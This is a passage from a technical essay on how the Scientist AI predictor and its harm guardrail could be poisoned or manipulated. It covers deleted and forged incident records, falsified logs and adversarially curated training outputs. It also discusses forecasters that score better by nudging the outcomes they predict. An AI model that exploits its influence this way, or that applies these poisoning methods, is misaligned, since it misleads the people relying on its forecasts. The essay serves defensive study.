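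The defence therefore depends on what the predictor believes about coordination, which it must also learn from data. Suppose it has records of 1,007 earlier groups of agreeing websites, nine of which turned out to be coordinated. If it initially treated every rate of coordination as equally likely, it now puts the chance that a new group is coordinated at (9 + 1)/(1,007 + 2), or about 1%. An attacker who deletes those nine records, leaving only true ones, lowers that chance to 1 in 1,000, and the same five websites then bring the claim's probability to 38% instead of 8%.

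The predictor could also use other evidence, such as shared wording or registration dates, but only if coordination is among its candidate explanations. Bengio and colleagues require "the claim is true" to be a candidate explanation for any assertion, but they don't require the same of "these sources are coordinated". The Explainer, the network that proposes explanations, has to generate that one itself.

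### How fragile is Bayesian inference?

If 20 records out of 16,560 can reverse a conclusion, posteriors might be fragile in general. Statisticians have argued about the related question of how much a posterior can change when the data stay the same and the model or prior changes slightly.

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, proved that two people with arbitrarily similar models can see the same data and reach opposite conclusions, however much data there is. This brittleness arises when observations are continuous, like temperature, and sufficiently precise. Problems with a few possible outcomes are safer. For example, if one coin in a bag of 102 always lands heads and the rest are fair, a randomly drawn coin that lands heads ten times in a row has a 91% chance of being the odd one. Miscounting the coins as 100 hardly changes that probability.

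The proof works by making a narrow range of observations much less likely under some of a model's parameter values. Suppose observations lie between 0 and 1, and someone wants to estimate their average after a single reading of 0.5. The original model has one parameter, which moves most of the probability from near 0 to near 1 as it increases, and its estimate is 0.5. The altered model is the same except that readings in a tiny interval around 0.5 are a billion times less likely for every parameter value below 0.999. The interval is so narrow that the two models give almost the same probability to any event. But the reading fell inside it, so Bayes' rule all but eliminates the parameter values below 0.999, and the estimate jumps to nearly 1.

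In *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, Wallstrom and Higdon (2013) replied that nobody would use such a model, because the notches sit exactly where the data fell. A statistician wouldn't know where to put them before seeing the data and wouldn't believe in them afterwards. In one of their examples, four readings between 0.15 and 0.40 lead to a sensible estimate of 0.26. Notches at those four points could push the estimate close to 1, even though the model gives readings that low a probability of about 10⁻³⁸ when the parameter is 0.99. Evans, in *Review (MR3407720) for Mathematical Reviews*, made a similar complaint about a companion paper, arguing that real measurements have limited precision and that it is no surprise if a large enough set of permitted priors gives every possible answer.

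Owhadi and colleagues answer that the worst case in a sensitivity analysis always depends on the data, so this objection would rule out sensitivity analysis altogether. They also argue that a method cannot learn from data without being brittle. In one example, they require every model to give the data a probability within a factor α of some reference value. The highest possible estimate is 0.5 before seeing the data and 1/(1 + 1/α²) afterwards. If α is 1, the estimate cannot change, so the method is perfectly robust but learns nothing. The highest estimate rises to 0.8 if α is 2, and to 0.99 if α is 10. When the tolerance applies to each record separately, the overall tolerance grows exponentially with the number of records. With a factor of 1.1 per record, the highest estimate reaches 0.98 after 20 records.

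At the end of that year, the statistician Larry Wasserman wrote in *Wasserman on Wasserman* (2013) that he thought the challenge was still unanswered. Much of the disagreement is about which changes count as small. In *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, Sprungk (2019) points out that Owhadi and colleagues average the change in a model over all possible data, which can hide a huge change at the data actually observed. Sprungk instead holds the data fixed and averages over the hypotheses. By that measure, a small enough change in the model causes only a proportionally small change in the posterior. Small changes in the prior are also safe, but this guarantee weakens as the posterior becomes more concentrated, so a small error in the prior can matter more than expected when there is a great deal of data.

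Sprungk's result seems the better guide to honest mistakes, since nothing ties them to the data. It is less reassuring about sabotage, because a company that read its own incident file before supplying the prior could tailor the prior to the file, which is what Wallstrom and Higdon considered implausible. In a posterior attraction attack, the attacker instead fits the data to a known model.

The brittleness result of Owhadi and colleagues may apply to Scientist AI even though its variables are statements that are either true or false. They extend the result to finely divided approximations of continuous systems, and a particular page of text is so improbable under any hypothesis that it resembles a very precise measurement. Brittleness also depends on how much of the prior is open to doubt. According to Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, inference is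 robust when the candidate priors differ in finitely many respects, and brittle when they agree on finitely many features and can otherwise differ freely. A prior over all theories of the world is probably closer to the brittle case, since its designers could check only some of its features.

### Discounting the data

One remedy is to trust the data less by tempering, which raises the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. This gives every record the same fractional weight in the formula above.

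Miller and Dunson (2015) give a justification for this in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*. An ordinary posterior assumes that the observed data are exactly what the model generated, while their coarsened posterior assumes only that they are close to it. The coarsened posterior is approximately a tempered posterior with power α/(α + n), where n is the number of records and α is smaller the more corruption the designer expects. The n records then count as nα/(α + n) records, which is always fewer than α.

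Their example tests whether an experiment succeeds exactly half the time. The designer wants to tolerate errors of about two percentage points, which gives an α of 1,250. Suppose the true rate is 50%, but corruption makes it look like 51%. With enough data, the probability that an ordinary posterior gives to the 50% hypothesis approaches zero. The coarsened posterior treats a million records as about 1,248 and still gives that hypothesis a probability of about 96%. If the data show 56%, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened posterior rejects the hypothesis.

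The drawback is that a coarsened posterior never becomes certain, however much good data arrives. Miller and Dunson acknowledge that it will be too vague if the data is less corrupted than the designer expected.

Tempering strong enough to counter deleted records can also make a guardrail withhold replies it would otherwise release based on honest records. After the staff delete both reports of harm from the sleeping pill, tempering with a power of one half raises the estimated harm from 2.4% to 3.7%, and the guardrail still releases the reply. A power of one tenth raises the estimate to 5.1%, just enough for the guardrail to withhold the reply. But for another drug with 20 honest reports and no injuries, the same tempering raises the estimate from 2.2% to 5.1%, so the guardrail would withhold that reply too.

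Tempering also can't restore the right answer, because it weakens true and misleading records equally. In the attacked microcredit data, raising the likelihood to the power 0.9 would widen the credible interval by about 5%, enough to include zero again, but the estimate would stay near +6.28. A policymaker would be more careful if they looked at the interval, but the estimate alone would still mislead them.

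Mild tempering barely reduces the accuracy of ordinary predictions. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) found that once a dataset is moderately large, all powers within a fixed positive range predict almost equally well. This suggests that mild tempering would do little to protect those predictions, and that designers cannot choose a power by checking which one predicts best. The result does not cover coarsening with very large datasets, because the power then shrinks towards zero.

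The attacker's calculation can also serve as a warning. Naveiro and colleagues note that their method can measure how fragile a decision is. Its simplest version, restricted to deletions, is nearly the same as an existing statistical check for influential records. The chatbot company could calculate how few deletions would change each of the guardrail's decisions, and seek independent evidence where the number is small. This would have flagged the Lake County decision before the attack. It works less well after an attack, because it can use only the records still in the file.

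## Predictions that change what they predict

An attacker can change what a predictor learns about the world by deleting or duplicating records. When people act on forecasts, the attacker may not need to touch the records, because changing how people react to a forecast changes which forecasts come true. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that correct public forecasts of social events were impossible, since people would respond to them. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces the reply to two papers from 1954, one by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and one by Herbert Simon. They proved that a correct public prediction exists if people's reactions are continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a jump in the outcome.

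Suppose someone publishes a forecast p of an event's probability, and let f(p) be the event's probability after publication. The forecast is self-consistent, or a fixed point, if f(p) = p. For example, suppose forecasting a 0% chance that a candidate wins draws enough sympathy votes to make the chance 20%, while forecasting 100% keeps enough supporters at home to make it 70%. The first forecast is too low and the second is too high, so if f has no jumps, some forecast in between is correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result from a single probability to forecasts over any number of outcomes.

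A correct forecast may not exist if people's response to forecasts changes abruptly at some threshold. For example, if every driver avoids a road when the forecast chance of a jam is at least 50% and takes it otherwise, any forecast will be wrong. Even when a correct forecast exists, the 1954 theorem doesn't show how to find one or what to do if there are several.

### Stable and optimal predictions

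The modern framework comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. One of their examples is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate because of it, and so makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and distinguish two kinds of good model:

- A **stable** model has the lowest expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces. Retraining on those data would return the same model.
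- An **optimal** model has the lowest expected loss of any model when each is tested on the data that *it* would produce.

Suppose a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time when the published forecast is 50%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the true chance. The stable forecast is 62.5%, which is also the true chance once people have seen it. The optimal forecast, which minimizes expected squared error, is 66.7%, although the true chance is then only 63.3%. Its expected squared error is 0.2333, against 0.2344 for the stable forecast. The optimal forecast is less accurate but scores slightly better because it makes the coin more predictable.

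Repeated retraining converges on the stable forecast. A model trained on flips made under the 50% forecast would predict 60%. Publishing that forecast raises the true chance to 62%, so the next model predicts 62%, the one after that 62.4%, and so on towards 62.5%.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in this way if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data shift when the parameters change by one unit, γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the data or the parameters. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are also close together. All the assumptions are needed. For example, if the loss is a straight line, retraining can switch the model's parameter between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the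 model affects the data.

The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that even under these assumptions exact convergence takes infinitely many rounds, so in practice people stop when the updates become small enough. The theorem is also unlikely to apply directly to a large neural network, whose loss generally doesn't curve upwards everywhere as a function of its weights. ε depends on the public as well as the predictor, so someone who makes people respond more strongly to forecasts can prevent a retraining loop from ever settling down when it otherwise would have.

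### Why proper scoring rules stop rewarding honesty

If a report moves the probability of the event, a forecaster under a proper scoring rule can gain by making the event easier to predict as well as by being accurate. With squared error, the expected penalty for reporting p is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first term is the inaccuracy of the report, and the second is the unpredictability of the event itself. An honest report brings the first term to zero but may leave the second higher than it needs to be. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

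p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½),

where f′(p) is the change in the true probability per unit change in the report. The best report is therefore honest only if the forecast has no influence at that point or happens to be 50%.

Suppose that 80% is the only self-consistent forecast of a bank run, and that moving the forecast by ten points moves the true probability by two points in the same direction. A predictor minimizes its expected penalty by reporting 90%, which makes the true probability 82%. The expected penalty is then 0.154, compared with 0.160 for honestly reporting 80%.

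Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where the only self-consistent forecast is not the best-scoring one, even when the world dampens the forecast's influence. Such cases aren't rare. If the world's reaction to a forecast varies smoothly and is drawn from a suitably spread-out random distribution, the probability that a best-scoring report between 0 and 1 is self-consistent is zero.

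They also showed that, for yes-or-no events under squared error, the report can be wrong by at most half the slope of f, or 10 percentage points if the slope is 0.2. A designer can make this bound as small as they like by choosing a different scoring rule, but the penalties for misreporting then become very uneven. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest report, and g(p) its slope. The error of the best report is f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p), so keeping it small everywhere requires g to grow exponentially. If the slope of f can be as high as 0.5 and the designer wants errors below one percentage point, an exponential rule penalizes a small misreport near 67% about 17 million times as heavily as the same misreport near 33%. A model trained with such a rule might learn almost nothing about the lightly penalized range. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule this accurate has penalties that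 vary exponentially.

Even this option is unavailable when there are three or more outcomes. When the forecast's influence is weak, the smallest error that any proper scoring rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly chosen linear reactions, the best-scoring report under the quadratic rule was an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

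These results are about a forecaster that takes its influence into account when it chooses a report. A training procedure can instead hold the outcome probabilities fixed, improve the forecast against them, and only then update the probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several such procedures, including the repeated retraining of Perdomo and colleagues, lead to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions. If there is more than one self-consistent forecast, the starting point determines which one training reaches.

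### A startup with three correct forecasts

Heitzig describes a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which affects how hard everyone works and how much funding the startup gets. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be correct if announced, so the oracle can't choose between them on accuracy. The 0.8 forecast is unstable, because announcing a slightly higher or lower number would move the actual probability further from 0.8.

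A score based on outcomes can settle the choice between self-consistent forecasts, but only by rewarding predictability. The expected squared error of a self-consistent forecast is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for a forecast of 0.8 and 0.09 for either 0.1 or 0.9. The score therefore rules out 0.8 but ranks 0.1 and 0.9 equally, although 0.1 means probable failure and 0.9 means probable success.

Suppose we add an attacker to the example, an early backer who wants to sell shares. The backer persuades a fund to promise extra money to any startup with a very high forecast, which raises the top self-consistent value from 0.9 to 0.95. The expected error at that value falls to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so a predictor scored on outcomes now favours 0.95. The backer hasn't forged or deleted any records, and the forecast is accurate because startups with this forecast succeed 95% of the time. Since 0.1 and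 0.9 were tied, even a shift from 0.9 to 0.901 would have made the predictor favour the higher value.

This comparison covers only self-consistent answers. Heitzig gives a formula for one version of the example, in which announcing 100% makes success 95% likely and announcing 0% makes it 5% likely. Either announcement has an expected error of 0.05, so a predictor free to report anything would do best by announcing 0% or 100%, even without the backer.

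### Four remedies and what they trust

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed scoring an oracle only on answers that nobody reads. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Hudson makes several predictors compete. Bengio and colleagues treat each released answer as an intervention and leave the choice among self-consistent answers to audited software. Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities.

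| Remedy | Answer about the startup | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle (Armstrong and O'Rourke) | 40%, if that is the chance of success without a forecast | The system that scores unread answers |
| Zero-sum scoring (Hudson) | A separate forecast for each decision open to the founder | That the predictors share the same information and care only about their scores |
| Interventions with audited selection (Bengio and colleagues) | 10%, 80% or 90%, depending on a written rule | The learned model of readers' reactions, and the rule |
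| Smallest self-consistent set (Heitzig) | 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values up to 40% | The learned model of reactions to sets and to silence |

**Counterfactual oracles.** Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle learns only from erasures, the episodes in which its answer stays hidden, which makes them an attractive target for attackers. If one answer in 100 is erased, 10,000 questions produce only 100 training records, and someone who corrupts ten of them corrupts a tenth of the oracle's training data. The operators also have to make sure the outcome can be measured. For example, an oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if they test the treatment after an erasure. And they mustn't put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

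Heitzig objects to the counterfactual question itself. Anyone who reads the answer knows that the premise "nobody reads this answer" is false, so if the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes a situation they are not in. In the startup example, the chance of success is 40% without any forecast, but it drops to about 31% if the founder and her investors read "40%".

The objection is convincing for the founder, but less so for someone who wants a warning. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that prove false because someone acted on them. So they need a forecast of what will happen if nobody hears the warning. The paper also proposes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the model that the oracle uses for planning. The operators no longer have to hide real answers, but they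 have to trust the model to represent a world in which nobody reads them.

**Zero-sum scoring.** People often react to a forecast by choosing an action, so a decision-maker could ask for a separate forecast for each action. A lone predictor can also manipulate this choice. In an example that Hudson takes from Othman and Sandholm, one action gives a good outcome with probability 50% and another with probability 25%. The decision-maker wants the good outcome, and the predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the predictor reports honestly, the decision-maker picks the first action and the predictor's expected score is −0.69. If it falsely reports 20% for the first action, the decision-maker picks the second, which is easier to predict, and the predictor's expected score rises to −0.56.

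Hudson adds a second predictor and subtracts each one's score from the other's. Both gain equally from a more predictable outcome, so that gain cancels out and only the difference in accuracy remains. The decision-maker also believes the more favourable forecast for each action. If both predictors report 20% for the first action, each scores zero, but either could report its honest estimate of 50%, get the first action chosen and beat its rival by 0.22. Hudson proved that in every equilibrium the decision-maker picks the best action and both predictors report honestly about it. Among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this.

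In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson deliberately set up training so that it could reward predictors for influencing the decision. Without the zero-sum rule, accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With the rule, both kept improving. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation that a model had already learned.

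The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, which poisoning could easily make false. If an attacker corrupts both predictors' data in the same way, they will agree on the same false forecast and neither will lose anything. If the attacker corrupts only one, so that it gives a bad action a 90% chance of a good outcome, a decision-maker who always believes the more favourable forecast will take that action. The corrupted predictor gets a poor score only after the action has been taken. The actions also have to be described in enough detail, because a forecast for "invest in the startup" can still influence how much people invest.

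**Interventions with audited selection.** Bengio and colleagues have the predictor estimate what would happen if the scaffold, the software around the predictor, set the released answer to q. This is different from learning that the scaffold had released q. A released forecast of 90% might be evidence that the startup was good to begin with, and treating the release as an intervention excludes that inference. The released answer should satisfy

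q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)),

where Q is the predictor's estimate, Q̃ is the released answer, and "do" marks the intervention. In words, q should still be the predictor's estimate after it accounts for the effect of releasing q. The posterior itself doesn't need a fixed point, because the training data are already settled and the released answer is just another possible cause of future events.

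If several values of q qualify, the scaffold has to choose among them. Its criteria must be explicit and open to audit, and may include a preference for the answer with the lowest predicted probability of harm. If no value qualifies, the scaffold can release one that comes close. An explicit rule has an advantage over leaving the choice to training, because an auditor can read the rule. But an audited rule can still be a poor one; for example, a rule that favoured the smallest expected squared error would choose 0.95 after the backer's intervention, just as a predictor scored on outcomes would.

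The scaffold is also limited to the fixed points in the predictor's model of human reactions. If someone plants reports that founders work harder after bleak forecasts and usually succeed, the predictor may estimate that a forecast of 0.1 would not come true, in which case the scaffold will never evaluate it. A preference for low predicted harm does not protect against this, because the harm estimates come from the same poisoned posterior.

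**The smallest self-consistent set.** Heitzig wants to leave the oracle no choice at all. A natural idea is to report the smallest set of probabilities that contains the true one after people have read the set. No such smallest set exists in the startup example, because {0.1} and {0.9} both qualify and have nothing in common. Heitzig therefore adds a condition. A reader may narrow the reported set C down to some smaller set C′ and act on that, so C should contain exactly the probabilities that such readings can bring about:

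C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The smallest set with this property always exists, by the Knaster–Tarski theorem. In the startup example, the oracle starts building it with 40%, the chance of success if it gives no answer. Announcing 40% would lead to 31%, so the oracle adds 31% to the set. It then works out the reaction to every subset of the new set, adds the results, and repeats. The final set contains every value from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values up to 40%. It excludes 80% and 90% because reactions that start from 40% drift downwards.

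The backer's scheme would not change this answer, provided that the extra money affects only reactions to high forecasts. Heitzig's even-handed variant, which includes every self-consistent forecast, runs from 10% to 90%, and the scheme would stretch it to 95%. An attacker could still change the smaller set by raising the chance of success when no forecast is made above the 80% threshold, since reactions would then drift up towards 90%. Estimating the reactions is another weak point, because we can observe the outcome only for the announcement that the oracle actually makes, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate the outcomes for the others.

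Heitzig suggests that a guardrail compare the highest probability of harm in the set with the threshold. This is cautious, but anyone who can widen the set can make the guardrail withhold more answers.

### Feedback across retraining

Bengio and colleagues let later datasets record the effects of earlier answers. A series of training runs therefore amounts to the repeated retraining that Perdomo and colleagues studied, even though each run ignores its own consequences. Whether poisoned data do lasting damage depends on the number of stable forecasts.

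The coin example has only one fixed point. If forged records push the first forecast to 90% and all later records are genuine, the next forecasts are 68%, 63.6% and 62.7%, so the damage is nearly gone after three rounds.

The startup example behaves differently. Suppose many similar startups consult the oracle, and each new version forecasts the success rate recorded under the previous one. If the first forecast is 40%, later forecasts fall to 31%, then 23%, and settle at 10%. If forged records push the first forecast to 85%, later forecasts climb slowly to 90% and stay there. Deleting the forged records afterwards wouldn't undo this, because by then many genuine records support the high forecast. Contextualization wouldn't help either, because the later successes really happened. A predictor that modelled readers' reactions well might capture how the success rate depends on the forecast,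 but the scaffold would still have to choose between the 10% and 90% outcomes.

A retraining process can also start to favour forecasts for their effects without anyone intending it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested when this happens. In one experiment, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best forecast is zero for both. But forecasting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness from the other at the next step, which makes later predictions easier. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this. Those trained with population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, often did. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made the problem worse.

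Another test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the learner's reward now and raises it one step later, so a learner trained only on its immediate reward should never cooperate. Gradient-based learners passed this test too, but population-based training often failed. A simple form of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience and involves no selection among learners, also failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80–90% of the time. A learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so cooperation tends to coincide with high rewards, and the algorithm can wrongly attribute those rewards to cooperating now.

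Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender that predicts which articles users will click. Population-based training made it more accurate, but users' interests also drifted further and faster. The extra drift appeared only among learners with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weaker predictors couldn't exploit the effect. The researchers also tried rotating learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's influence benefited its successor. This mostly worked in the two simple tests but not in the recommender simulation.

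These were toy environments, and the recommender simulation had drifting interests built in. They do support the rule, part of consequence-invariance, against choosing among saved versions of a predictor by their accuracy after launch. But that rule binds only the developer. Customers can still select for accuracy after launch by keeping forecasters whose public predictions come true and abandoning the rest. Hudson lists economic competition among the ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence even if its designers never train it to.

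People can also shape later datasets by choosing which of a model's outputs to keep. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, study a company that shows users several outputs and trains its next model on the ones they pick. Earlier work had found that if all users choose sincerely, such a model converges on the outputs they like best. Wei and Zhang add malicious users, whom a competitor might hire. If a fraction φ of users are malicious and everyone chooses from a large number of outputs, the share of output x in the next model is

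p_new(x) = p(x) × [(1 − φ) e^r(x) / E(e^r) + φ e^s(x) / E(e^s)],

where r(x) is how much sincere users like x, s(x) is how strongly malicious users favour it, and E is the average over the current model's outputs.

Suppose the model initially gives careful and reckless advice equally often. Sincere users give careful advice three times the weight of reckless advice, and malicious users do the opposite. By this formula, the share of careful advice eventually rises to 100% if malicious users make up less than a quarter of the total. It settles at 90% if they make up 30%, and at 70% if they make up 40%. If half the users are malicious, it stays at 50%.

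More generally, Wei and Zhang proved that average output quality, as judged by sincere users, keeps rising as long as malicious users' preferences are not negatively correlated with those of sincere users. If the correlation is negative, that guarantee disappears, and mixing real data into each round doesn't restore it. In earlier work on training without such curation, adding real data did help to keep models stable.

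The Scientist AI predictor would be less exposed than these models because it doesn't train on outputs that users prefer, and because contextualization would label a copied forecast as an earlier predictor's output. But the label would not show that someone had kept the reassuring forecasts and discarded the alarming ones. The predictor would need other evidence of that selection, as it would with deleted incident reports.

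## Calibration under adversarial and self-referential questions

Some events have no forecast that stays correct once people have read it. Calibration is a weaker standard because it compares forecasts with frequencies over many occasions and doesn't require any single forecast to be right. In the 1980s and 1990s, statisticians worked out when a forecaster can guarantee calibration against an opponent.

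### A Bayesian's certainty and an opponent's reply

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that a Bayesian who learns each outcome before making the next forecast is certain of being calibrated in the long run. For rain forecasts, a tester can check the days with a 30% forecast, or any other set of days, such as Mondays or days that follow rain, as long as the choice uses only what the forecaster knew before the outcome. If the set grows without limit, the forecaster believes with probability 1 that the share of rainy days in it will approach the average forecast for those days. This is because, under the forecaster's own beliefs, each error has an expected value of zero given everything known beforehand, so the average error over the set approaches zero.

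This certainty prevents forecasters from consistently correcting their forecasts in response to a bad record. Suppose a forecaster names a temperature each day and believes tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to be above or below it. Over several thousand days, the maximum is above it 80% of the time. Under the forecaster's beliefs, those days were like tosses of a fair coin, so the record was practically impossible, but it gives no reason to change tomorrow's figure. Changing it would be inconsistent with those beliefs. Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their own beliefs as tentatively as they would treat a statistical system, which people modify or discard when its predictions clearly conflict with reality. In a comment printed with the paper, Joseph Kadane pointed out that consistent beliefs need not be accurate. For example, someone who is sure that it will rain on every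 odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is still consistent.

Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no prior guarantees calibration on every sequence of outcomes. Suppose that whenever the forecast is a, the true chance of rain is f(a), where f is a function that never satisfies f(a) = a. For example, f could add 50 points to any forecast up to 50% and subtract 50 points from any higher one. It then rains on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast and on 20% of the days with a 70% forecast. The function has to jump somewhere, because a continuous one would have a fixed point. An opponent who knows the forecaster's prior and the data so far can do this without seeing the forecasts, because they can calculate each one in advance.

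### Why randomising helps

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra treated forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature. Nature can prevent calibration if the forecaster cannot randomise, but a forecaster who chooses partly at random can guarantee calibration whatever Nature does.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose the forecaster announces only multiples of 10%. For each value, it keeps a tally of the number of rainy days when it gave that forecast, minus the number the forecast implied. The tally for 0% can't be negative, and the tally for 100% can't be positive. So either some value has a tally of zero, and the forecaster announces that value, or some value with a positive tally is immediately followed on the scale by one with a negative tally.

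Say the tally is +6 at 40% and −3 at 50%. The forecaster announces 40% with probability one third and 50% with probability two thirds. Rain would worsen the tally at 40% but improve the one at 50%, and a dry day would do the opposite. Multiplying each tally by its possible change and by the probability of that forecast gives:

- **Rain:** ⅓ × 6 × 0.6 − ⅔ × 3 × 0.5 = 0.2
- **No rain:** −⅓ × 6 × 0.4 + ⅔ × 3 × 0.5 = 0.2

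The result is the same either way, so Nature gains nothing by choosing the weather, and a finer scale makes the remaining 0.2 smaller.

This works only if Nature has to act before seeing which forecast the forecaster drew. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) uses the term "leaky" for forecasts that Nature sees before acting. Nature can then make the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. Randomising would protect a secret forecast of next week's weather, but not a published forecast of a bank run.

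### Forecasting by correcting past errors

The tallies are an example of defensive forecasting, which chooses each forecast to offset past errors. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) describes two varieties, a randomised one that began with Foster and Vohra and a continuous one that needs no randomness. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) shows how much the continuous variety can achieve with simple bookkeeping.

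Their simplest forecaster is designed only to make its average forecast match the overall frequency of the event. It forecasts 100% if the event has happened more often than predicted so far, and 0% otherwise. In effect, it repeats the last outcome, and after T forecasts its average forecast is within 1/T of the overall frequency. A guardrail built this way would withhold a reply only if the previous reply had hurt someone.

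The general method tracks errors on many features at once. Write Φ(x, p) for a list of numbers describing the case x and the forecast p, and yₛ for the outcome of an earlier case s (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). For each possible forecast p, the forecaster calculates

S(p) = Σₛ ⟨Φ(x, p), Φ(xₛ, pₛ)⟩ (yₛ − pₛ),

where the angle brackets measure how similar the two lists are. S(p) is positive if the event happened more often than predicted in similar past cases. The forecaster then follows three rules:

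1. If S(1) ≥ 0, forecast 100%.
2. Otherwise, if S(0) ≤ 0, forecast 0%.
3. Otherwise, search for a value of p between 0 and 1 where S(p) = 0, and forecast that.

With any of these choices, (y − p) × S(p) is zero or negative whether or not the event happens, so the accumulated errors grow slowly. The average error on each feature is at most M/√T, where M is the maximum length of Φ.

This holds even if the opponent sees the forecast before acting. It doesn't contradict the result about leaky forecasts, because the features must change continuously with p, which gives only a weaker property called smooth calibration. Against the opponent who makes the event happen only when the forecast is below 50%, the forecasts settle around 50%, some slightly above and some slightly below. In an exact test, which treats each forecast value separately, the event always follows 49.9% and never follows 50.1%.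 A smooth test groups nearby forecasts, and within the group the event happens about half the time.

Smooth calibration can therefore hide a serious failure. Suppose an attacker injures a chatbot user exactly when the guardrail's estimate falls below its 5% threshold. A smoothly calibrated guardrail would hover around 5% and dip just under it about one time in twenty. Injuries would follow about 5% of its estimates, as they should. But the guardrail would release only the replies rated just under 5%, and every one would lead to an injury. Keeping the estimates secret wouldn't help, because releasing a reply reveals that its estimate was below 5%.

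Random rounding turns smooth calibration into ordinary calibration when the opponent can't see the rounded forecast. On a scale with steps of 5 points, for example, 89% becomes 90% with probability 0.8 and 85% with probability 0.2. The guarantee is weak for rarely used forecasts. For a million forecasts rounded to whole percentages, Perdomo and Recht's bound allows the predicted and actual numbers of events to differ by about 25,000 at each value, at 95% confidence. A value used only 20,000 times could therefore be completely wrong without violating the bound.

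### What calibration leaves out

Dawid noted that someone who always forecasts the long-term frequency of rain is well calibrated. The same is true of the earlier guardrail that rates every reply at 3%, the overall rate of harm, and withholds nothing. Suppose 300 of 10,000 chatbot replies lead to harm, and half of that harm comes from the 500 replies about overdoses. A guardrail that rates overdose replies at 30% and all others at 1.6% is also calibrated, and it withholds the replies behind half of the harm. The second guardrail does better on squared error, a proper scoring rule, with an expected score of 0.025 against 0.029, but calibration alone cannot distinguish the two. A saboteur could exploit this by scrambling the subject labels in the incident file while leaving every recorded outcome correct. If the predictor relied on those labels to recognise overdose replies, it would go back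 to rating every reply at 3% and remain calibrated.

A predictor with an average error of 0.001 over 10,000 questions has a total error of 10, so it could give a probability of zero to ten events that are certain to happen. An attacker who finds those ten questions can ask only them, and the predictor will be wrong every time. A much smaller error can get a harmful reply past the guardrail. If the true risk is 10%, underestimating it by slightly more than 5 points is enough, and the same total error allows nearly 200 such mistakes. A calibration check might not reveal the ten worst errors. If they are among 5,000 replies that the guardrail rates at 0%, only 0.2% of that group leads to harm.

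**A falsified log.** Suppose again that 300 of 10,000 replies lead to harm, but support staff record 200 of these as harmless. A predictor that gives every reply a 1% chance of harm is perfectly calibrated on the log, though the true rate is 3%. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) showed in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that a consistent Bayesian always expects to be calibrated if the outcomes of all earlier events are known. Without that feedback, a further condition is needed. The chatbot company's predictor gets feedback on what staff write, not on what happens to users, so Dawid's theorem applies to the event "the log will record harm".

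Correcting the predictor against this log makes it worse. A predictor that started at the true rate of 3% would appear to have predicted 200 too many injuries, and either recalibration or defensive forecasting would push it down towards 1%. The company could find the problem by contacting users itself. Of the 9,900 replies recorded as harmless, 200 did harm, so checking 150 of them at random would have about a 95% chance of uncovering at least one false entry.

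### Epistemic caution in Scientist AI

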